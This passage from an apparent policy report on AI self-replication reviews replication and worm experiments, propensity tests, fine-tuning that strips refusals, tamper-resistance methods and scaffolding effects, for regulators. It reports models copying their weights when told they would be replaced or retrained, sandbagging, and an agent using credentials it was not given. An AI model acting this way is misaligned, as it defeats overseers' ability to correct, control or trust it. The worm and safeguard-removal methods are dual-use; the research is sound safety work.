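To test whether a copy could make further copies, Palisade saved the state of a machine after a successful replication and directed the agent on that machine at a new target. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 10 of 114 attempts on the second target, and in 6 of the 94 attempts on the third in which it did not refuse. Combined with the 19% success rate on the first target, these rates imply that an unaided chain of three replications would succeed about once in 900 attempts if no agent refused or got a second try, though an agent outside the laboratory could keep trying.

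The smaller and newer Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain on real rented machines. The researchers started it in Canada with one set of instructions, and in 2 hours and 41 minutes it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different type of flaw each time. The researchers then stopped the experiment, though the last copy was working and could have continued. They had prepared all four machines and arranged for each agent to find the next target under the same name, so the experiment shows that such a chain can happen, but not how often it would.

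These tests provide little evidence about the last of the four parts, keeping a copy running. Palisade counted a copy as a success as soon as it answered. No administrator tried to remove the copy, and it did not have to cover its running costs.

### A worm on a simulated company network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let copies run for longer in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks rely on. The researchers built a worm that used a language model to work out a separate approach for each machine. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip, and they did not retrain it.

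They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of them, and the longest line of descent had seven generations. It spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network. Individual break-in attempts succeeded only 44% of the time, but when one copy failed to break into a machine, other copies would try again later.

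In these main runs, however, each copy contained only the scaffolding, not the model. The team had only 30 suitable chips for several simulated networks, so every copy sent its requests to a shared pool of model servers. The researchers tested the full procedure separately, including setting up the model on a new machine, and it worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The abstract combines these two experiments when it describes a worm that runs on stolen computing power.

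The model kept making errors when it installed the worm's software by itself, so Guan and colleagues gave it tools built for the task. With these tools, it installed the software on 88% of the machines it had taken over. The team therefore also wants evaluators to test models together with their scaffolding.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The worm could read public security notices, and it took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. A model can therefore gain abilities after its approval, without anyone changing it, when new information appears. Because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, Guan and colleagues did not trust its logs and checked each machine directly for a running copy.

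*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the experiment is stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed. This seems right, because the researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, and the network had no antivirus software or firewalls.

### Small models on household devices

All the machines in Palisade's test had expensive chips, which limits where copies could go. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked whether a replicating agent could do without such chips.

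The researchers first tested whether small models can run on cheap hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of device. The researchers also split a version of Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a 100-word paragraph would take five or six minutes.

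In a separate experiment, the researchers set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices and placed a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself across and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not complete the whole sequence. Nolan reports that when they left notes for later copies, their success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

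Zhou and Freeman predict that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their historical rate. They write that small replicators "may be possible soon after", and expect them to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices taking days to double.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized the study, pointing out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was more sympathetic, calling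 the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer's point about the missing login is good, and Zhou and Freeman accept that it makes their result an upper bound. His complaint that they told the programs to spread is weaker, because a test of capability has to tell the model what to do. The most serious limitation, which The Dispute Index also lists, is probably that GLM-5.2 was too big for the simulated devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server. Switching off that server would have stopped the worm from spreading further.

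Another difficulty is that the 26-billion-parameter model occupied 15 of the TV boxes, so a worm built on it would have to capture and coordinate a group of boxes to make one slow copy. Much smaller models fit on a single cheap device but are far less able. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a model with 1 billion parameters on a home computer with 4 GB of memory and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It switched on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. Saxton also quotes the Anthropic researchers' concession that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

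### How much the easy targets matter

Critics of Palisade's study made much the same complaint as Kurtzer. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the outcome to look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that a full language model is much larger than an ordinary worm, and that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's network would look suspicious.

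Palisade acknowledges many of the ways its test was easier than a real attack. Each website stored login details for the underlying machine, which real websites rarely do. The instructions named the target, and every target had suitable chips and enough disk space. The researchers think a replicating agent's main bottleneck would probably be finding machines on the internet that have this hardware, are reachable and are poorly enough protected, though they did not test this.

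The argument about size is strong for the largest models, some of which reportedly have more than 5 trillion parameters. It is weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one chip that costs $1–2 an hour to rent. Even the larger Qwen model's 119 GB of weights might not stand out at an AI company, where staff routinely transfer files of that size. Palisade adds that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. That comparison somewhat overstates the agent's chance of going unnoticed, because the agent takes over an expensive chip that somebody else is waiting to use, which few ordinary intruders do.

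How much easy targets matter also depends on how the agent gets its second machine. They matter a great deal for a worm, which has to break into every machine it spreads to, but hardly at all for the online shop's agent, whose owner has given it the credentials to rent servers. That agent only has to do the copying and installation, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed those steps in 29 of the 35 runs in which it had control of the target. The critics' objections therefore do little to reduce concern about agents that already have broad access.

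Tests that focus on weights also miss agents that can spread without copying any weights. The essay *Personality self-replicators* considers agents built with OpenClaw and similar frameworks, whose character and instructions are stored in text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could spread by copying those files to any machine with access to a suitable model. The files are more than two million times smaller than the weights Palisade's agents had to move, so nobody would notice the traffic. Palisade's test would not count this as replication, but a group of such agents could be a nuisance well before any model can steal its own weights.

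### Whether models try

In all these experiments, people told the agent to replicate. In a propensity test, evaluators leave out that instruction, give the agent some other task and the means to copy itself, and watch what it does.

A 2025 study put agents under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster, a group of machines that software manages together. Palisade reports that more than half of the models tested tried to replicate. The 2026 version of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes tests of this kind, with scenarios in which services are overloaded or shrinking. That version covers 13 models, seven of them open-source.

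Some earlier experiments gave the model a reason to escape. Frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developer would replace them. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although measured capability was rising.

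These results are compatible. Models have tried to replicate when the situation gave them a strong reason to, and otherwise they mostly have not. The rate depends so much on the scenario that it is hard to give any model a single propensity score. More than half of the models made an attempt, but that figure doesn't show how often each one did so or whether its instructions allowed the copying.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. The Shanghai laboratory checks separately for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms in an evaluation to hide its abilities. In a replication test, a sandbagging model would look exactly like one that couldn't replicate.

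### What a pass or a fail would tell an authority

One well-documented success in an end-to-end test is enough to show the authority that a model can replicate itself, at least against easy targets. But because the examiners told the model to replicate and owned both machines, it has violated only a ban on the capability itself, such as the one in the Beijing statement. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, has already failed by that standard.

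A hosted model that fails the way Claude Opus 4.6 did can install a model whose weights it can access. Whether it could obtain its own weights depends on its provider's security, which Palisade did not test.

A pass is harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 would have passed, because it produced no working copies in the 85 runs it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 had only a slightly higher final score, with 6 working copies in 37 runs, but in another 20 runs it started the software on the new machine. It was often one step short of a working copy, and a downstream developer's better tools might have let it finish. An authority that saw only the final scores would miss this and think the two models similar, so it should also ask for the record of each stage.

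Propensity tests come closest to measuring the behaviour that a red line forbids. If a model copies itself after examiners have clearly told it not to, even in only a few runs, that is good evidence against approving it with the same access. If it never tries, that result covers only the scenarios the examiners thought to test.

Neither result should be assumed to hold for a new version of the model. GPT-5.4, released four months after GPT-5.1, produced 12 working copies in 36 runs.

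## How fine-tuning can bring back a forbidden behaviour

Some of the models in Palisade's test could replicate themselves but often refused. If a downstream developer trained the refusals out of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the model's success rate against the first target would rise from 7% to 19%, assuming the refused runs would otherwise have succeeded about as often as the rest. The model would have learned nothing new about copying itself. An authority that had approved it because of its refusals would have relied on a safeguard that any user with the weights could remove.

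### What fine-tuning changes and what it costs

During training, a program gives the model a batch of examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, which completes one *step*. The original training of a large model repeats this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from the finished weights. The model already has its grammar, facts and programming skills, so it needs comparatively few steps to learn a new behaviour. The developer can supply examples of good answers for the model to imitate, or let the model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed (*reinforcement learning*).

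*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, sets out a scale of changes that starts with writing a better prompt and ends with *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Fine-tuning is one of the deeper changes on this scale.

Many developers leave the original weights unchanged and use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) to train a small add-on instead. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, and a typical table might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin tables, for example one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, which hold a total of 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original. Multiplying the thin tables gives a full-sized table of corrections, which the software adds to the original. People can share the add-on as a separate small file, so an inspector who checked only the main file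 would find the approved model unaltered.

The original training of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Fine-tuning can take far less computing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) spent about 17 hours on two chips trying to teach a much smaller model the biology its developers had kept from it. They used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion in the model's original training. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the likely cost at about $200.

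Removing a model's refusals through fine-tuning costs almost nothing, but teaching it a difficult skill may cost far more. When OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, it assumed a computing budget of at least $1 million. The model's original training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour, so such an attacker would be spending about a quarter of that or more.

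### Why refusal is easy to train away

Developers usually teach a model to refuse late in its training, after it has learned most of what it knows. This changes how the model tends to respond to certain kinds of request, but leaves most of the underlying knowledge and skill in place because nothing in the refusal training requires the model to lose them.

A 2023 paper by Jain and others, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, "creating the illusion that they have been modified". A little more training on a relevant task can then bring the hidden ability back. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss fits this description. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores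 on general tests held up.

Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2023, when Qi and others published *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* The title is also the paper's main finding. The models of that time are obsolete, but more recent ones have the same weakness.

### Removing safeguards on purpose

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. It scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. It counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general ability, to exclude models that the tampering had simply broken. Tampering could push all 21 models above 0.74, including those that researchers had specially hardened.

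Most of these models had at most 8 billion parameters. Early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone does not seem to protect a model. Nobody has shown the same result for the largest open-weight models, which need much more hardware to fine-tune.

The difficulty of fine-tuning a large model gives the public limited protection, because someone only has to do it once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

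Fine-tuning can also affect hosted models, but their providers have more control over it. Several providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can use it to override a hosted model's safeguards. The provider can screen the training data and withdraw the altered model, though detecting disguised harmful examples is still an open problem. OpenAI could do neither for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

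### Losing safeguards by accident

A downstream developer can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, on harmless data. This weakened its safeguards, but much less than malicious fine-tuning did. The model's average score for harmful answers was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

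These figures measure answers to harmful questions, not whether an agent that used to ask before copying itself would stop asking. Fine-tuning could have that effect, however. Suppose the online shop fine-tunes its server agent on a year of commands typed by its human administrators. The administrators had settled in meetings or by email when to start new machines, so the commands never show them asking permission. The agent may learn that starting machines without asking is normal. If some of those machines ran the shop's own AI model, the agent may also learn to put copies of the model on new machines unprompted.

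The shop would probably not notice. It would find that the agent had become better at looking after servers, and would have no reason to test for self-replication. Accidental failures like this may matter more to a licensing authority than deliberate tampering, because honest companies far outnumber attackers and are the ones that will follow a rule to retest a model after changing it.

### Adding new skill

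A model that cannot do a forbidden task is harmless in that respect even if it never refuses. But fine-tuning can also add ability, which Wallace and colleagues studied separately from removing refusals.

Researchers tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they combined specialist data with training in using a web browser. The model improved substantially on many of the tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles like those security specialists solve in competitions. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and it failed every exercise on a simulated network unless the researchers gave it hints.

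Most of the model's remaining failures in cybersecurity came from misjudging how long commands would take, having trouble with its tools, and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so training it on a few hundred more puzzles did not fix these problems.

Self-replication probably resembles the cybersecurity case. Palisade traced many failed copies to slow file transfers and to models running out of context, which are also general problems. If so, someone who fine-tuned a weak model to replicate might gain less than by waiting for a better general-purpose model. This is a guess based on one experiment with a model that is now more than a year old.

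Fine-tuning can also produce the skill as a by-product. A company that fine-tunes a model to be a better server administrator improves the same abilities that replication requires. The company's work is legitimate, and the finished model might refuse improper requests as reliably as before. But an authority that approved the base model because it could not replicate would no longer have grounds for its decision.

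### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced one of the best-known methods, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

TAR simulates the attack during training. The software briefly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model, as an attacker would. It then measures how much dangerous knowledge the copy has recovered and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less. It also penalises changes that make the model worse at ordinary tasks. The software repeats this hundreds of times with different attacks.

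Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to restrict three kinds of specialist knowledge in a model with 8 billion parameters. They then tested the model against as many as 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Restricted field | General knowledge, before TAR | General knowledge, after TAR | Restricted knowledge, no defence | Restricted knowledge, TAR model after attacks |
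|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 28.6 |

The attacks recovered little of the restricted knowledge, but the TAR defence lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The defence worked less well for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one. The refusal result is more relevant to a ban on self-replication, because a model's trained refusal to copy itself is a learned behaviour rather than knowledge.

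Later studies were less encouraging. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and others cautioned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. Hossain and colleagues tested a published TAR model and found that its worst score for harmful answers was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. Its score on a test of general ability had also dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18, though partly because it did not give answers in the requested format.

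Developers of these defences often report that their methods survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred steps. This is partly because attackers can try attacks that the developers didn't think to test.

The defences may still be useful against weaker threats. Hossain and colleagues also ran a limited attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. A defence called Booster, once tuned for this attack, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This attack is closer to what might happen if a careless company fine-tuned a model on unchecked data. An authority could reasonably ask for a defence that prevents such accidents, as long as it did not assume the defence would also stop attackers.

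Newer benchmarks are meant to measure more realistically how well a model's safeguards hold up. *TamperTest* tests a model throughout fine-tuning, not only before and after, which would show whether its safeguards weaken gradually or fail all at once. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves may be able to get around its safeguards without changing the weights.

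### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about risky biology.

Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

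The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the other defences in the study. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other defences. This is the best result so far for any safeguard built into open weights. But the same people designed the defence and the attacks, so the caution about TAR applies here too.

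The method does not stop a model from using supplied text to answer questions on a subject it never learned. A filtered model answered questions about dangerous biology well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a second defence helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

The effectiveness of filtering also seems to depend on how thorough it is. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model performed about as well in biology as they would have expected without the cut. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the data is much weaker than removing it. But it does mean that an authority should not accept a developer's statement that it filtered the training data as sufficient evidence.

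O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, possibly because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

### Testing the worst version before release

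Even if nobody can guarantee that safeguards will survive fine-tuning, a developer can test what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Its researchers altered the model as a well-funded attacker might, using the company's best training methods, and then ran the usual safety tests on the altered versions.

The fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss generally scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be under its "High" threshold for both biology and cybersecurity. They scored slightly higher than other open-weight models on some biology tests. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the existing danger, and published the weights.

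A worst-case test gives an authority much better evidence than a test of the model as delivered, but its result is still an estimate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their scaffolding simple, so someone else might draw stronger capabilities from the model. They also did not test self-improvement, the third field in which OpenAI sets a threshold, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and they thought fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. Self-replication was not among the three fields because OpenAI had moved it to its research categories a few months earlier.

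Few developers publish tests of this kind. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

GLM-5.2's developer, Z.AI, and the research group Concordia AI now recommend such tests in the framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026. The framework treats worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release and proposes lower capability limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones. It also recommends releasing models in stages, which lets a developer stop if it finds a problem early. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way, first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through hosted access, and finally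 to the public as downloadable weights.

The framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, for lack of substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. This is surprising, since an agent built on an open-weight model does not have to steal its own weights, and Z.AI's own GLM-5.2 completed every step of Anthropic's worm experiment. The framework does adopt red lines on loss of control from a companion document, so a developer following it would still have to suspend release of any model that crossed one.

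Another difficulty is deciding what to compare the result with. OpenAI emphasised *marginal risk*, the danger a new model adds to what people can already download. By that standard, one more open-weight model that can replicate itself adds little, because Qwen3.6-27B already can. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn, however, that a series of releases could each add a little risk and together add a great deal. A behavioural red line forbids the act however many other systems can do it. An authority would have to decide in advance which standard applies, since the same test result could lead it to approve a model under one and reject it under the other.

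### Do these defences suit self-replication?

Researchers developed most of these defences with weapons in mind, especially biological ones. There is a good argument that they will work less well against self-replication, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Self-replication is mostly ordinary system administration, and the instructions for it appear in manuals, programming forums and the documentation of almost every cloud company. If a developer removed them all, the model could not do much of the work people buy AI agents for. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is easier to filter out, because it is specialised, few customers need it, and a filter can recognise much of it by its vocabulary.

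Attackers also have an easier task with self-replication. O'Brien and colleagues thought the main difficulty for attackers in their study might be finding good data, since the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity data and tests they drew on had cost more than $200,000 to create. By contrast, text about running servers is free and plentiful. An agent with internet access could also read the instructions when it needed them, which filtering does not prevent. Some of Palisade's agents found model weights online unprompted, so agents should be able to find a manual too.

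There is little evidence on how much a model loses when such skills are removed, and the findings are mixed. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can remove dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and give offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as their example. In the TAR experiment, restricting cybersecurity knowledge lowered general knowledge scores by 7.5 points, while restricting biosecurity knowledge lowered them by 12.6, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

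However, the TAR figures are weak evidence against it. Tamirisa and colleagues measured general knowledge with multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects, but left out the subjects closest to the one they were restricting. A model could therefore have become much worse at managing servers without its score falling. A better experiment would restrict the skills needed for replication and then test the model on ordinary administrative jobs, such as moving a database or repairing a failed service.

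Some parts of the task might be easier to separate. An agent that has to break into its next machine needs to know about security flaws, and a developer might be able to restrict some of that knowledge. This could slow down a worm, but not an agent like the online shop's, which can rent its servers. A developer could also try to remove only the material on installing and running language models. That subject is narrower than system administration, but it covers much of what AI companies' own engineers do, and an agent could still look it up.

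A model's refusal to copy itself without permission is therefore the easiest safeguard for developers to add without making the model less useful, but it is also the kind that fine-tuning removes most easily. It is still worth having in hosted models, where the provider can check it after each change, and in open-weight models that honest companies use without modifying them. It offers hardly any protection against someone who has the weights and wants the model to replicate.

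An authority could account for this by requiring the developer to run the replication test both on the submitted model and on a version with its refusals removed. For an open-weight model, the result for the altered version should count for more, because one person can release that version to everyone. If the altered version replicates, the authority has to choose between keeping the weights off the public internet and accepting that the ban will depend on controls outside the model.

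## How scaffolding can produce the behaviour without changing the model

An authority could detect fine-tuning by comparing an agent's weights, including any add-ons, with the approved version. Scaffolding leaves the weights unchanged, so the comparison would find no difference, even if the agent could now do things the model failed to do in its approval test.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the online shop has built its server agent around an approved model, and the website slows down. The scaffolding sends the model text containing the goal, a list of tools and the latest measurements. The model returns text that includes a request to check how busy each machine is. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffolding runs it, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back. The model's next output might include a request to rent another machine. This continues until the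 model returns a message that the task is finished or the scaffolding reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

METR (2026) calls a bare version of this loop ReAct. It describes OpenAI's Codex, a commercial coding agent, as much the same loop with a better file-editing tool. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the main loop can also start sub-agents.

The model retains nothing between steps, so it can continue a task only because the scaffolding gives it the record of what has happened so far at each step. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.7-Max to write whole programs using a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. The agent took an average of 104 steps per program and read about 4 million tokens, mostly because the scaffold resent the growing record at each step.

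A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the record eventually gets too long. mini-SWE-agent then stops, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026). Claude Code and another scaffold, OpenCode, shorten the record automatically so the agent can continue, though it may lose a detail it needs later.

### What tools, credentials, memory and sub-agents add

Tools let a model act on the commands it writes, and they can also change how an agent solves a problem. Liu and Han at first let their agents use the internet while repairing faults in public software. In 71% of those runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the website, the model still solved only 237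 of those tasks, so about a third of the successes had depended on access to a single site. Researchers are right to block the site when they want to measure programming skill, but an examiner who wants to know what a deployed agent could do should probably leave it open.

Credentials add no skill, but they determine whether a command works. The shop's agent sends the same request for a new machine whether or not its scaffolding holds the key to the cloud account, but the cloud company rejects the request without the key. Agents can also acquire credentials that nobody meant to give them. Fortune (2026) reported one such incident, in which Claude obtained and used a security company's credentials.

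Long-term memory lets a task outlast a conversation. The scaffolding saves notes to a file and loads them the next time it starts the model. In Zhou and Freeman's worm experiment, such notes nearly doubled the success rate of later copies on one task. OpenClaw, the open-source framework that *Agents of Chaos* examines, combines memory with a scheduler, so an agent can resume work without being asked. This can lead to replication that nobody intended. If an employee once told the shop's agent to copy the website's software to a new machine whenever traffic was high, the agent might still follow that note a year later, when the software includes the agent's own model.

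Sub-agents let the scaffolding use one model in several roles. In METR's Triframe scaffold, an adviser suggests a strategy, several sub-agents propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffolding carries out only the best-rated proposal. Suppose a model proposes a workable action one time in five. If five sub-agents make independent proposals and the raters always recognise a workable one, the chance of success rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The real gain is smaller because raters make mistakes and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

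Adding components to a scaffold can raise or lower an agent's score. Hu and colleagues added them to a minimal scaffold one at a time. Without them, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 on the program-writing test. Tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points, and sub-agents with jobs specific to the test added 5.9. General-purpose sub-agents lowered the score, and shortening the record lowered it by 4.9 points. All the components together raised the score by 7.4 points.

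### Expressing the gain as training compute

A five-point gain may be trivial on one test and a major advance on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore proposed a common unit based on *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They add scaffolding to a model trained with compute C and measure its new score. They then estimate C′, the compute a similar model would have needed to reach that score without the scaffolding. The *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C.

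One of their examples comes from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in a scaffold called LATS, outscored the newer GPT-4, which was given only a few worked examples. The models' training compute is not public, but common estimates are 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By those estimates, the gain from the scaffold was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

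For each answer, the scaffold considered five options at each of up to eight stages and called the model twice for each option, using up to 80 times as much computing as asking once. That would cost too much for a service with millions of users, but somebody who needs one difficult task done could afford it.

Both models are long obsolete, but the example shows a weakness in licensing rules based on training compute. On these estimates, GPT-4 would have been above ControlAI's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations and GPT-3.5 below it, even though GPT-3.5 with the right scaffold did better on this programming test.

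The figure of 10 is rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on scores from other papers, and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than compute. The gain also varies greatly between tests. They estimated a gain of about 400 for the same scaffold on a set of factual questions, but from only two data points.

The ratio has no meaning for some tasks. A language model without scaffolding cannot run a chemistry experiment, so no amount of extra training compute would match what the scaffolding adds. The same is true of self-replication, because no model, however capable, can copy a file until somebody connects it to software that can.

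### More recent measurements

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) used SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software faults, to compare a simple loop with the best scaffolds built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the success rate by almost 40%. It seemed to be narrowing in the institute's latest tests, but the institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or agents were running out of harder tasks.

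Other researchers have found effects ranging from very large to almost zero. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) surveys published scores, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that a score measures the model and scaffold together, and *SpatialBench* (2025) tests agents on biological data. The table shows how much a single model's score differed between two scaffolds.

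| Model | Task | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Repairing software faults | 23.2% | 38.8% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Analysing biological data | 38.4% | 61.7% | *SpatialBench* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Repairing software faults, harder set | 45.9% | 55.4% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Writing whole programs | 42.9% | 52.3% | Hu and colleagues |
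| Claude Opus 5.5 | Repairing software faults | 93.1% | 95.1% | Liu and Han |

The largest gap for a recent model is in biology, where a specialised scaffold also beat Claude Code by 13.6 points. An authority that tested a model only in a popular general-purpose product could therefore underestimate what a specialist firm could achieve with it. But a better scaffold need not be more elaborate. GPT-4o got its higher score with Agentless, a deliberately narrow scaffold.

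### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

If they do, an authority could test a strong model in one ordinary scaffold and worry less about what others might build. Some good evidence suggests that they do. Hu and colleagues found that, among the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead over the minimal scaffold on fault repair shrank from about 6 points for the weakest to 2.7 for the strongest. METR measured the length of tasks that agents could complete and found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own general-purpose scaffolds.

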